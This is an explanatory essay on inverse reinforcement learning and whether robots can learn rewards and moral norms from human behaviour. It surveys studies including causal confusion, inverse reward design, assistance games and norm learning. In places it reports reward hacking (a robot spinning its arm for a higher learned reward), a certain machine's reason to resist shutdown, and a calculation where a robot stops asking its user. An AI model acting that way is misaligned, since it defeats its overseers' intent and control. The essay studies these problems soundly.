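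The method was less reliable from a different starting position. Some participants who were protecting their clothes also happened to keep the cup well away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. When asked to keep the cup near the table, people lowered it gradually, although the feature for that task favoured lowering it at once. The robot therefore classed a single demonstration as erratic even though it had the right feature, but the 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify that feature.

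People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works. For this, the researchers estimate β from how directly the push changes the features the robot knows about:

β = k / (2λ × (effort of the push − effort of the gentlest push with the same effect))

Effort is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight given to effort. Suppose k/2λ is 1 and the cup's height is the only feature in the robot's model. If a person pushes the cup straight down with an effort of 1.1, when 1 would have been enough, β is 10. If she twists the cup upright with an effort of 6 and happens to lower it by the same amount, β is 0.2. The robot converts β into a probability that the push was about a feature in its model, and scales its learning by that probability.

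Another 12 people tested this by correcting a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted than assuming that every push made sense, but when it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. The method kept the robot from learning the wrong thing, but someone would still have to give it a feature for the cup's angle before it could learn what the person wanted.

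### Rewarding what happened to go with success

Giving the robot more features creates the opposite problem, because the learned reward may favour something that accompanied good behaviour in the data but did not make it good. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this using comparisons between pairs of simulated attempts. The researchers generated the comparisons from a known true reward and supplied all the features needed to express it. Each reward was learned from 52,326 comparisons and predicted new ones accurately. The researchers then trained robots on the learned rewards and on the true rewards.

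| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. To simplify, suppose the true reward is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, while the learned reward is minus its distance in front of the mouth, counting positions behind the mouth as negative. At 20 cm, 10 cm and 0 cm in front, both rewards are −20, −10 and 0. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 but the learned one is +10. The simulated robot accordingly moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

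The learned reward gave the failing feeding policy a score of 277 and the successful one 124, so the robot was doing what the reward favoured, and poor training was not the cause of the failure. For the reaching task, removing irrelevant features such as the speed of the joints greatly improved the results, but an engineer has to know which features are irrelevant to do this. Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to whether a reward would produce a good policy, since some rewards that were more than 99 per cent accurate still produced bad ones.

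The experiment used comparisons, but demonstrations can leave the same gap. If every demonstration approaches the mouth from the front, the recordings alone contain no evidence about what lies behind it.

Policies trained on a correct reward can make a similar mistake. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training. Some programs learned to run to the right, even though they were rewarded for getting the coin. Even with a correct reward, it is therefore safer for the robot to use the reward to plan or retrain in the new setting than to carry over a finished policy.

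### Why a better optimiser can do worse

A reward can also fail when optimisation leads the robot into situations that the data did not cover. In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues' learned reward was lower for folding the arm than for reaching the target, but it also rose with the speed of one joint. Joint speeds in the recorded attempts were too low for this to matter much, but the robot trained on this reward folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward for this behaviour was 45, compared with only 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward.

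The problem can grow with the number of options a planner considers. Suppose many untested motions are equally good, and the learned reward for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of 10 motions will overestimate its reward by about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 motions, the average overestimate rises to about 3.2, because a larger set is more likely to include a motion with a large error in its favour.

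IRL methods that let the robot practise during training can correct some errors in the reward. In guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, if the robot starts spinning its arm, the next update lowers the reward for doing so. Tien and colleagues likewise recommend collecting feedback repeatedly as the robot learns. These corrections stop once an engineer freezes the reward and uses it in a new setting.

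### Keeping several rewards in play

Instead of settling on one reward, a robot can keep every candidate that fits the evidence and act cautiously where they disagree. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this idea to rewards that an engineer has written by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, and only in the kind of environment she had in mind:

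P(written reward, given the true one) is proportional to exp(β × true reward earned in the training environment)

The "true reward earned" is the average true reward the robot would earn by following the written reward in the training environment. In the simulated example, an engineer tests her robot on maps that are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The robot then works on maps that are 5 per cent lava. Since the training maps had no lava, the robot would have behaved the same way on them whatever number she assigned to lava. The method therefore keeps candidate rewards that penalise lava heavily as well as candidates that do not.

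The robot also needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty, because averaging the candidates would discard it. Suppose the delivery robot does have a separate feature for flower beds but has never encountered one. Three equally likely candidates set the penalty for flowers at 0.5, 2 and 8 per metre. Crossing 5 m of flowers would incur a penalty of 2.5, 10 or 40, compared with 20 for the pavement. The average is 17.5, so a robot that uses the average drives through the flowers. A robot that plans for the worst candidate compares 40 with 20 and takes the pavement. The off-road vehicle that avoided unfamiliar traffic cones used a similar rule.

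In simulation, a robot with this kind of caution avoided lava far more often than one that followed the written reward literally. Caution also helped when two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed on the new maps, where one classified lava as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot went to a place that both classified as the target. The method still worked when the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements that followed a different pattern for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, because that step could label lava as the target before planning began.

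Caution also makes a robot miss opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The robot also needs a reference point, because a reward is high or low only relative to something else. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes comparing each state's reward with the reward of some baseline features. In the original tests, typical behaviour from training worked best as the baseline, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

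The method also needs a candidate close to the true reward. Suppose the robot again records flowers as grass, and its candidates for the penalty on grass range from 1.9 to 2.2 per metre. Crossing 5 m of flower bed then carries a penalty of between 9.5 and 11, compared with 20 for the pavement. The flower bed has the lower penalty under every candidate, so even the most cautious planner drives through it. Engineers can add more candidates, but none will distinguish flowers from lawn unless the robot can measure a difference between them. Bobu and colleagues' check might detect the problem if the driver were there to push the robot away. Without him, the robot has no reason to stop and ask, because all its candidates lead to the same route.

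## Can moral behaviour be captured by a reward inferred from conduct?

Even a cautious delivery robot needed a person present to keep it out of the flower beds. Stuart Russell, who with Andrew Ng gave IRL its standard form, has proposed that advanced machines should always depend on people in this way. They would infer what people want from how people behave, remain uncertain about those inferences, and ask people for guidance. If this approach works for avoiding flower beds, perhaps it can also teach a machine about honesty and fairness.

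### Russell's proposal

Quanta Magazine lists three principles from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

One argument for the proposal is that evidence is plentiful. Nobody can write down everything people care about, but people reveal a lot of it in what they buy, avoid, repair and apologise for. Russell adds, in slides on the website of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, that there is vast evidence of people's attitudes to behaviour. Thefts, for example, leave complaints, arrests and excuses as well as missing goods. A machine that learned from all of this would have far more evidence than the Crusher vehicle had after a few hours of driving.

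The other argument is that uncertainty makes a machine easier to control. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective while off. Russell, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, expects a machine that is unsure of the true objective to be more deferential. A person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something people do not want.

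Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a robot, Robbie, that could book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with an average of 10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose every value in the range is equally likely. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will accept whenever the value is positive, which is 60 per cent of the time, and the room is then worth 30 on average.

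value of booking without asking = 10

value of asking first = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Robbie therefore serves Harriet better by asking. If it already knew what she would decide, asking would gain nothing.

The result also depends on Harriet being a good judge of what suits her. Suppose she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, whatever the room is worth. She then turns down some good rooms and accepts some bad ones, which are worth −20 on average.

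value of asking first = 18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e

This falls below 10 when e exceeds about 0.31, and a robot that simply maximised her welfare would then book without asking. Such a machine defers only while it rates people's decisions highly enough. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell likewise says that the good results are provable "under certain assumptions".

Even when the assumptions hold, they guarantee only that Robbie does what Harriet wants. If she plans to pay with a stolen card, Robbie will ask her whether to go ahead, and she will say yes.

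### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) developed the assistance game, also called cooperative IRL, which is played by a person and a robot. It was meant to address two flaws in simply having a machine infer a person's reward and pursue it. First, a person's behaviour in the morning may show that she wants coffee, but the robot should learn to help her get it, not to want it for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches does not teach it very well, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has been on the heat too long.

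In an assistance game, the human and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, human's action, robot's action; θ)

Here s is the state and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Both players' scores depend on θ, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nobody has programmed them to teach or learn.

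In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

| What she makes | Worth to her | What the robot then makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
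| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

Making two staples would be her best choice if there were no robot, but it would not show the robot how slight her preference is. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's later work. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which the robot assumes that she acts as if it were not there.

The researchers also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A robot that used maximum entropy IRL did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. But the teacher was a program, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. Assistance games are also hard to compute. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update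 For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues greatly reduced the computation and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

A bigger problem for moral learning is that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the human already knows θ. This is reasonable for staples, but people are often unsure what they owe one another. The basic game also has only one human, and they leave groups with competing aims to later research. The robot's uncertainty makes it ask only while there is somebody to learn from. When teaching ends, the best policy in their model is to act on the average estimate, as the delivery robot did when it went through the flowers.

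### When theft pays

Critics have raised many objections to learning morality from conduct. Each may concern either inferring the reward from behaviour or using a reward function at all. An objection is of the second kind if it would still apply had a wise person written the reward function by hand.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated customer in a shop. A trinket is worth 60 to the customer and has a price of 30. The customer can buy it, steal it or leave without it, and being caught stealing carries a penalty of 100. Let p be the chance of being caught, and suppose a caught thief keeps the trinket, as the scoring rules imply. Then, ignoring a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop,

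buying = 60 − 30 = 30

stealing = 60 − 100p

Theft pays when p, the chance of being caught, is below 0.3. If p is 10 per cent, stealing is worth 50 on average. If a caught thief also had to return the trinket, theft would pay only when p was below about 0.19. A machine that uses IRL to learn from a customer who finds theft worthwhile will learn to steal.

The same customer pays in a shop where the chance of being caught is 40 per cent. A machine that observed only this shop might infer that the customer respects property, and nobody would notice the error until the machine worked somewhere without a guard.

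The example shows a problem with learning from conduct rather than with rewards in general, since a person writing the reward by hand could penalise theft. Behavioural cloning would copy the thief too. Arnold and colleagues accept that the problem affects any method that learns morality by observation, but argue that IRL's mistakes are harder to correct, for instance by talking to the machine, because IRL is opaque. That criticism applies more to a large neural network than to a short list of weights, which an engineer can read and change.

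Russell has a good reply. His machine would try to satisfy everyone's preferences, including the shopkeeper's, rather than copy the customer. Suppose the shop paid 20 for the trinket.

| | Customer | Shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 40 |
| Undetected theft | 60 | −20 | 40 |

Buying the trinket and stealing it produce the same total because paying only moves money from one person to the other. Adding up these gains and losses therefore gives a machine no reason to choose the purchase. Including the shopkeeper's anger, the cost of locks and guards, or the loss of trust when theft is common would usually count against stealing. But many people would say that the theft is wrong because the trinket belongs to the shop, even if nobody ever noticed.

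A machine that observes a customer stealing could also learn from the shopkeeper's complaint and the penalty for theft. These show that other people condemn the theft, so they are better evidence about morality than the theft itself. But they only show what people think is wrong, and communities have punished harmless behaviour and tolerated cruelty.

### Whose conduct counts?

Engineers could keep a robot from learning to steal by choosing honest demonstrators, but to do that they must already know that stealing is wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks who the moral expert would be, and whether the data should include everyone's behaviour or leave out people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable. The Stanford helicopter team could recognise an expert pilot by watching him fly, but people who disagree about ethics will often disagree about who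 is a moral expert.

Gabriel's underlying point is the philosophical distinction between facts and values. What people do, or believe they should do, does not settle what they ought to do, because they may be mistaken. He lists several ways in which the preferences people reveal can be a poor guide:

- People sometimes want things that harm them, for example because of addiction or ignorance.
- They have preferences about how others should live, and some want to see others suffer.
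- They adapt to hardship. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel notes that a person with few opportunities may come to expect little, so a machine guided by her choices would give her little.

One response is to correct the preferences before using them. Russell told Quanta Magazine that his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. He has also suggested that machines learn "meta-preferences", or preferences about how one's own preferences may change. Some philosophers would use the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed. Gabriel answers that the observed behaviour can't supply such a correction. And a rational, well-informed person might still want to hurt someone.

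These arguments show that observed conduct cannot settle what is moral, but it can still be useful evidence. Children learn right from wrong among people who behave imperfectly, and many grow up able to criticise those people. But children also hear explanations, receive correction and argue back, while a machine that only watches does none of these things.

Writing the reward by hand would not avoid the gap between facts and values either, since the writer could also be mistaken. Gabriel accepts that any machine will in practice follow somebody's beliefs about value. He therefore thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. IRL could help show what people believe, but someone would still have to decide how to settle their disagreements.

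### Wishes that nobody has shown

People's behaviour also reveals only a small part of what they care about. Gabriel notes that emergencies matter morally but are rare, so there is little behaviour to learn from. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it.

He argues that a machine could still work this out, because many of our values explain one another. We can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, since we know that people value their health. In his main example, Miriam has a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, its value to her is the difference it makes:

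value of vaccination = (average outcome if vaccinated) − (average outcome if not)

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She thinks vaccination will reduce her chance of flu from 30 to 10 per cent, so vaccination is worth (−10) − (−30) = 20 to her. If a new strain makes the vaccine useless, its value drops to 0. A machine that had learned only that Miriam likes being vaccinated would still send her to the clinic. If it had learned that she went to avoid flu, it would no longer send her, and it could also predict that she would rather not sit beside a colleague with flu.

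De Font-Reaulx blames the way researchers represent what people want. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much someone prefers it, but it does not record that they value one outcome because of another. An IRL system that takes Miriam's choice as a sign that vaccination is rewarding misses that she values it as a way to avoid flu. The criticism applies less well to a system that has flu among its features and the vaccine's effect in its dynamics, because that system could explain her choice by her wish to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx suggests building such world models into IRL. Even then, one vaccination would not show whether she values the vaccine for itself or for preventing flu.

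De Font-Reaulx's argument makes Russell's proposal more promising, since a machine with a model of these connections could predict how people would feel about a disaster that has never happened. But it doesn't narrow the gap between facts and values. He treats values as psychological facts, and he leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if she does so only because she wrongly thinks it is nearly harmless.

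### Norms that depend on the past

The next difficulty would remain even if the machine had perfect information about what people value. Most of the robots described so far used a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state, the action and perhaps the next state. But many moral norms depend on earlier events, such as whether someone made a promise, who joined the queue first, or whether someone has already apologised.

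Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem using two abstract rules about what must follow what. In a more concrete version, a care robot has to take turns between two patients at opposite ends of a corridor, so from the corridor it should go to the patient it did not visit last. If its state records only that it is in the corridor, the right move varies while the state stays the same. Any Markov reward has a best policy that always makes the same move in the same state, so the robot can maximise its reward by visiting one patient over and over. If it tossed a coin instead, half the time it would return to the patient it had just left.

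Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One of their simplest examples is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. Another can be turned into a norm about equal treatment. Suppose a hotel robot checks out two guests, Ann and then Ben, who are both late. It must either waive the late fee for both or charge both. Let W and C be the rewards for waiving and charging, and suppose the robot keeps no record of what it did with Ann.

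| What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Waives both fees | W(Ann) + W(Ben) |
| Charges both | C(Ann) + C(Ben) |
| Waives Ann's, charges Ben | W(Ann) + C(Ben) |
| Charges Ann, waives Ben's | C(Ann) + W(Ben) |

The first two totals add up to the same amount as the last two, so both fair options cannot score higher than both unfair ones, whatever numbers an engineer or an algorithm chooses.

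Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

The natural reply is to give the robot a memory. If its state records how it treated Ann, the reward can penalise it for treating Ben differently, and one extra yes-or-no entry would also let the care robot take turns. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and others resolved a counterexample from the 2021 paper by enriching the state in this way.

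Adding a yes-or-no fact about the past to the robot's state works well for one norm, but the number of states grows quickly as norms are added. Twenty such facts split each present situation into 2²⁰ versions, more than a million. Arnold and colleagues point out that a robot ready for every conceivable norm would need its entire history in the state. It would then never be in the same state twice, so it would have no repeated situations to learn from.

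The robot could instead store only the morally relevant history, which Arnold and colleagues call "moral splitting", though they add that something other than IRL would have to choose that history. Once engineers have provided a feature for broken promises, IRL can estimate how much a broken promise counts, just as it can estimate a penalty for flower beds once the robot can tell them from lawn. A neural network might learn which past events to remember, but only if those events visibly affect the demonstrations. The objection therefore applies to every reward that ignores the past, including one written by hand, and it is much weaker once somebody has worked out what the robot should remember.

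### Intentions, reasons and what might have happened

Moral judgement also depends on things that may not show in an action. Arnold and colleagues give the example of somebody opening a fire hydrant, who may be putting out a fire, cooling off the neighbourhood's children in a heat wave, or breaking water restrictions during a drought. Different actions can also serve the same norm, as when one person calls a nurse for someone in pain and another holds his hand.

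IRL handles the second kind of case better than copying does, because it infers a purpose from the actions. A reward for relieving pain could explain both the call and the held hand. The hydrant case is harder. The machine might distinguish the cases if it could see the fire, the children and the notice about water use, but it would have to infer what she intended from what she did and what she probably knew.

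We also judge people by what they would have done in other circumstances. A customer who pays only because a guard is watching deserves less credit than one who would pay anyway, although their recorded conduct is the same. Possibilities are also hard to express in a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines what Markov rewards can express in three classes of task, including "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

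One can reply that a robot's inner life does not matter as long as it behaves well. If it would pay in every shop, with or without a guard, few customers will care why. A robot is also easier to check than a person, since engineers can test the same software in a thousand simulated shops. This reply is strong for machines with narrow jobs, but weaker for a machine that works among people and makes mistakes, because the people affected will want to know why it acted as it did and whether it will do so again. Arnold and colleagues therefore want machines that can give reasons and accept correction while they are acting. A reward function, whether inferred or written by hand, can be part of such a machine, but saying that the machine maximised its reward does little to explain why it acted.

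### When does a reward-driven machine count as moral?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, examine more closely how reasons fit into rewards. They use a familiar philosophical example in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but come across a drowning child. You should save the child, but the promise still counts for something, which is why you feel you should apologise afterwards.

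Knoks and Slavkovik argue that moral reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and are more than numbers that one can always add together. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1,000 for saving a child and 5 for keeping a promise. If it cannot do both, it will save the child, which is right. But it compares the two only as amounts, and the higher total does not show that it has let someone down. An engineer could add a reward for apologising, but she would have to think of it first.

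They also propose that such a machine's behaviour can be called moral only if the machine has a moral reward function separate from any reward for its own success. An action is then morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises the moral reward. By this standard, the customer in the shop is not acting morally even when it pays, because its rewards concern only its own gains and losses.

A reward inferred from everyday behaviour would usually fail the test as well, because people act from mixed motives and the reward would not separate conscience from self-interest. The estimate of how much courtesy drivers show one another has the same problem.

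The condition is about the machine's structure, so it does not guarantee that the moral reward is a good one. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem from 2016 by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman, in which a machine does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake three people a cake or to kill them, but can ask a companion. The best policy is to ask and then do whatever has the higher ethical reward, which in one of the two cases means killing three people. Asking gives the machine better information about the standard it has to follow without improving that standard, which is also the trouble, in a milder form, with Harriet's stolen card.

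Using several reward functions, one for each value, answers part of the objection. Knoks and Slavkovik look favourably on a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that does this and ranks the values in a fixed order. The robot satisfies the highest value as far as it can before turning to the next. Because the values stay separate, engineers can see that the robot broke a promise in order to save a life. But because the order is fixed, a robot that ranks preventing harm first will break a solemn promise if doing so spares somebody a scratched finger. People change the order to suit the case, which the method cannot do.

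### Rights and the limits of adding up

Gabriel thinks machines built to maximise rewards will fit some moral theories more easily than others. Utilitarianism, in which the goal is to produce the greatest total happiness, has much the same structure as reward maximisation. Theories that give people rights do not, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would benefit more people.

A large penalty does not fully capture the rule against violating someone's rights. If violating a right carries a penalty of 1,000, a machine will violate it to give 1,001 people a benefit of 1 each. If the penalty is infinite, any action with even a tiny chance of violating a right has an average reward of minus infinity. Nearly every action has such a chance, so the machine could not choose among them. A reward written by hand would have the same problems.

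Arnold and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which engineers state the norms explicitly in formal logic, and the machine maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. They illustrate it with a nine-square grid containing two goals. A norm forbids the goal that is easier to reach and may have the higher reward, so the machine goes to the other one. DriveIRL's safety filter similarly removes dangerous trajectories before the learned reward scores the rest.

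The hybrid still allows machines to learn from people. They could translate spoken instructions into logical rules, or infer rules rather than rewards from observed behaviour. Gabriel notes that the most promising methods for constraining a reward-maximising machine need a full statement of the constraints in advance, and that the machines tend to respect them only approximately. Norms can also conflict, as when the nearest water for putting out a fire is under a drought restriction, and then somebody has to decide which norm should take priority.

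### Standards for a role

All these repairs still base the machine's behaviour on preferences, or on a reward that stands for them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that starting point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They deny that preferences adequately represent what people value, and that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. They argue that a machine should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim at the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. In their view, everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate and agree on those standards.

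A customer without the required prescription might ask a robot at a pharmacy counter for a medicine. The customer and the pharmacy's owner would both prefer the sale, but the standards of the robot's role forbid it.

A defender of preferences could answer that the rule exists because the public wants medicines handled safely, so a machine that counted everyone's preferences would also refuse. That may often be true, but the machine would have to reconsider the rule with every customer, and it would make an exception whenever the total favoured one. Much of a prescription rule's value comes from not letting the person behind the counter decide case by case.

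This objection applies to any machine whose final aim is to satisfy preferences, whether it learned them through IRL or another method. It still allows reward functions as a tool. An engineer could write a reward for following the pharmacy's standards, and IRL could learn how good pharmacists handle what the standards leave open, such as how long to spend explaining a dose to a nervous customer. Records of pharmacists at work could also help the machine learn what the standards are, but they would include some improper sales. To recognise those, the machine would need the pharmacy's rules, or the complaints and reprimands that followed.

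## What happened when researchers tried to teach machines norms from behaviour?

Several groups have tried to teach machines norms from examples, using video games, small grids and simulated roads, which are all much simpler than a pharmacy counter. In most cases a computer program gave the demonstrations, so researchers could compare the inferred norm with the one they had programmed, which nobody can do with a real pharmacist. This also meant that the researchers had decided what was right before the learning began.

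### Learning what to avoid

In the game Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. Swallowing a capsule briefly lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts, which earns 200 points each. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) treated eating ghosts as wrong and tried to teach this to an agent through examples alone.

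To produce the examples, the researchers trained a program with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. It then played 100 games, making a random move 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The researchers ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on the recordings, using four features that together make up the game's own scoring.

| Event | Points in the ordinary game | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
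| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.84 |
| Winning | 500 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −500 | −234.34 |

A policy trained on the learned reward ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts. But the learned penalty for eating a ghost was too large. It was equivalent to missing about 342 dots, while the demonstrator's penalty was worth at most 100. As with the penalty for grass, any large enough number leads to much the same behaviour.

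Noothigattu and colleagues trained a second policy to earn the game's ordinary points and a third component to pick one of the two policies at each moment. Users can see which policy is in control. With a moderate weight on the norm, the machine played for points until the ghosts became edible, then switched to the policy that spares them. But a person has to set that weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine ate many ghosts at 0.215 and almost none at 0.22.

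The group's 2019 journal article on the system is titled *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, but not eating ghosts is an ethical value here only because the researchers chose it to stand for one. They also supplied "ghosts eaten" as a feature, so IRL had to find only the sign and size of its weight, and they tested the result in the same maze.

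Many real norms allow exceptions, as when a driver breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, therefore used maximum entropy IRL to learn penalties instead of outright bans. Their method takes the reward for the task as known and looks for what to subtract from it:

reward with norms = reward for the task − learned penalties

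They tested it on nine-by-nine grids where each straight move carries a penalty of 4 and breaking a constraint carries a penalty of 50. A constraint could apply to a particular square, a colour or a type of move. If moves always succeeded, an agent would make up to 12 extra straight moves (a penalty of 48) to avoid one violation. Given 100 generated demonstrations, the method almost never reported a constraint that did not exist, provided that small overestimates did not count as errors.

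Glazier and colleagues did not count the constraints that the method missed. They thought a count would be misleading, because the demonstrators had no reason to go near some of the forbidden squares. Missing those constraints hardly matters in route planning, where nobody needs to use the squares, but similar gaps are more worrying for moral norms, because most people never come close to committing a serious crime in daily life.

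The researchers also tested the machine on new grids with different layouts. Penalties learned on the first grid helped the machine learn faster and earn more reward on the second. But it received 50 fresh demonstrations for each new grid, and the new grids still used colours.

### Treating common behaviour as ethical

Demonstrations of one task done both well and ethically are expensive to collect. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed using records of people going about other business, on the assumption that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its goal. They presented this as a cheaper alternative to IRL. An engineer writes the reward for the task, and the method adjusts it in two cases:

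- The machine gets a penalty if it is more likely than people to do something that people hardly ever do.
- It gets a bonus if it is less likely than people to do something that people usually do. Training then makes that action more attractive.

In one test, a robot had to cross a 10 by 10 room to fetch milk. Sixteen babies were on the floor, five of them crying, and the task reward did not depend on them. The "human" data came from a program that moved at random, except that 95 per cent of the time it avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to it. The robot learned to do both, and it comforted more babies than the simulated people did because it planned its whole route, while they reacted only to what was beside them.

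In two driving tests, the same algorithm learned opposite behaviours from different data. In the first, the simulated drivers it learned from steered around injured cats, and it learned to avoid them too. It hit far fewer cats than a machine trained on the task reward alone, without significantly more collisions with cars. In the second, the drivers picked up elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, and the algorithm learned to seek them out. Picking someone up meant driving through their position, which is also how a car would hit a cat.

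The method has trouble when good behaviour is rare. Suppose one passer-by in a hundred stops to clear broken glass from a path, and the engineer has set the threshold for "hardly ever" at 5 per cent. A robot that clears glass more often than people do will receive a penalty for it. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, a robot that keeps to it may get a bonus for speeding up. Glazier and colleagues objected that counting actions is likely to produce many false constraints, and that a designer has to set the thresholds by hand.

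### Norms as logical formulas

Sparing ghosts and avoiding cats depend only on the present. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, who had argued with Thomas Arnold that ordinary rewards cannot express norms about the past, tried inferring logical formulas instead. Their 2017 paper *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* uses linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A norm about borrowing could take the form

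always (if borrowed, then eventually returned)

The algorithm combines and alters candidate formulas over many rounds to find simple ones that the demonstrator rarely violates. Kasenberg and Scheutz showed that this could work in two simple simulated environments.

People can read such a formula and object to it, which is an advantage over a neural network. The engineer still has to supply the basic terms, such as "borrowed" and "returned". A formula can also fit the recorded behaviour without being a norm. For example, "always return books on a Tuesday" fits the behaviour of a reader who happens to return all her library books on Tuesdays.

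### When demonstrators disagree

The experiments so far had one standard of good behaviour each. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, considered demonstrators who care about different things. Their method learns a separate reward from each demonstrator with adversarial IRL. It then asks a judge to compare pairs of the machine's attempts, and uses the answers to set the weights in

combined reward = w₁ × (task reward) + w₂ × (first demonstrator's reward) + w₃ × (second demonstrator's reward)

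In the larger of two tests, a robot had 50 moves in a 16 by 16 grid. It could deliver parcels, help people and clean dirty tiles, and it could break vases by stepping on them. An engineer-written reward covered only the parcels. The demonstrators and judges were all programs. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. A judge then answered 25 questions according to a desired ratio, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned. The robot matched most of the ratios closely, but it matched them much less closely when the researchers made a tenth of the answers random.

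Peschl and colleagues then tried a hostile judge, who always preferred the attempt that broke more vases. When only the two learned rewards were combined, the robot still broke fewer vases as training went on, because the method doesn't allow negative weights. If a broken vase counts as −1 in both demonstrators' rewards, it counts as −(w₂ + w₃) in the combination, which the judge's answers can never make positive.

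The researchers point out that this protection works only if every demonstrator's reward leads to safe behaviour. The same rule would also preserve any failing the demonstrators shared. If neither demonstrator ever helped people in wheelchairs, and neither learned reward gave credit for doing so, no weighting of the two rewards would make the robot help them.

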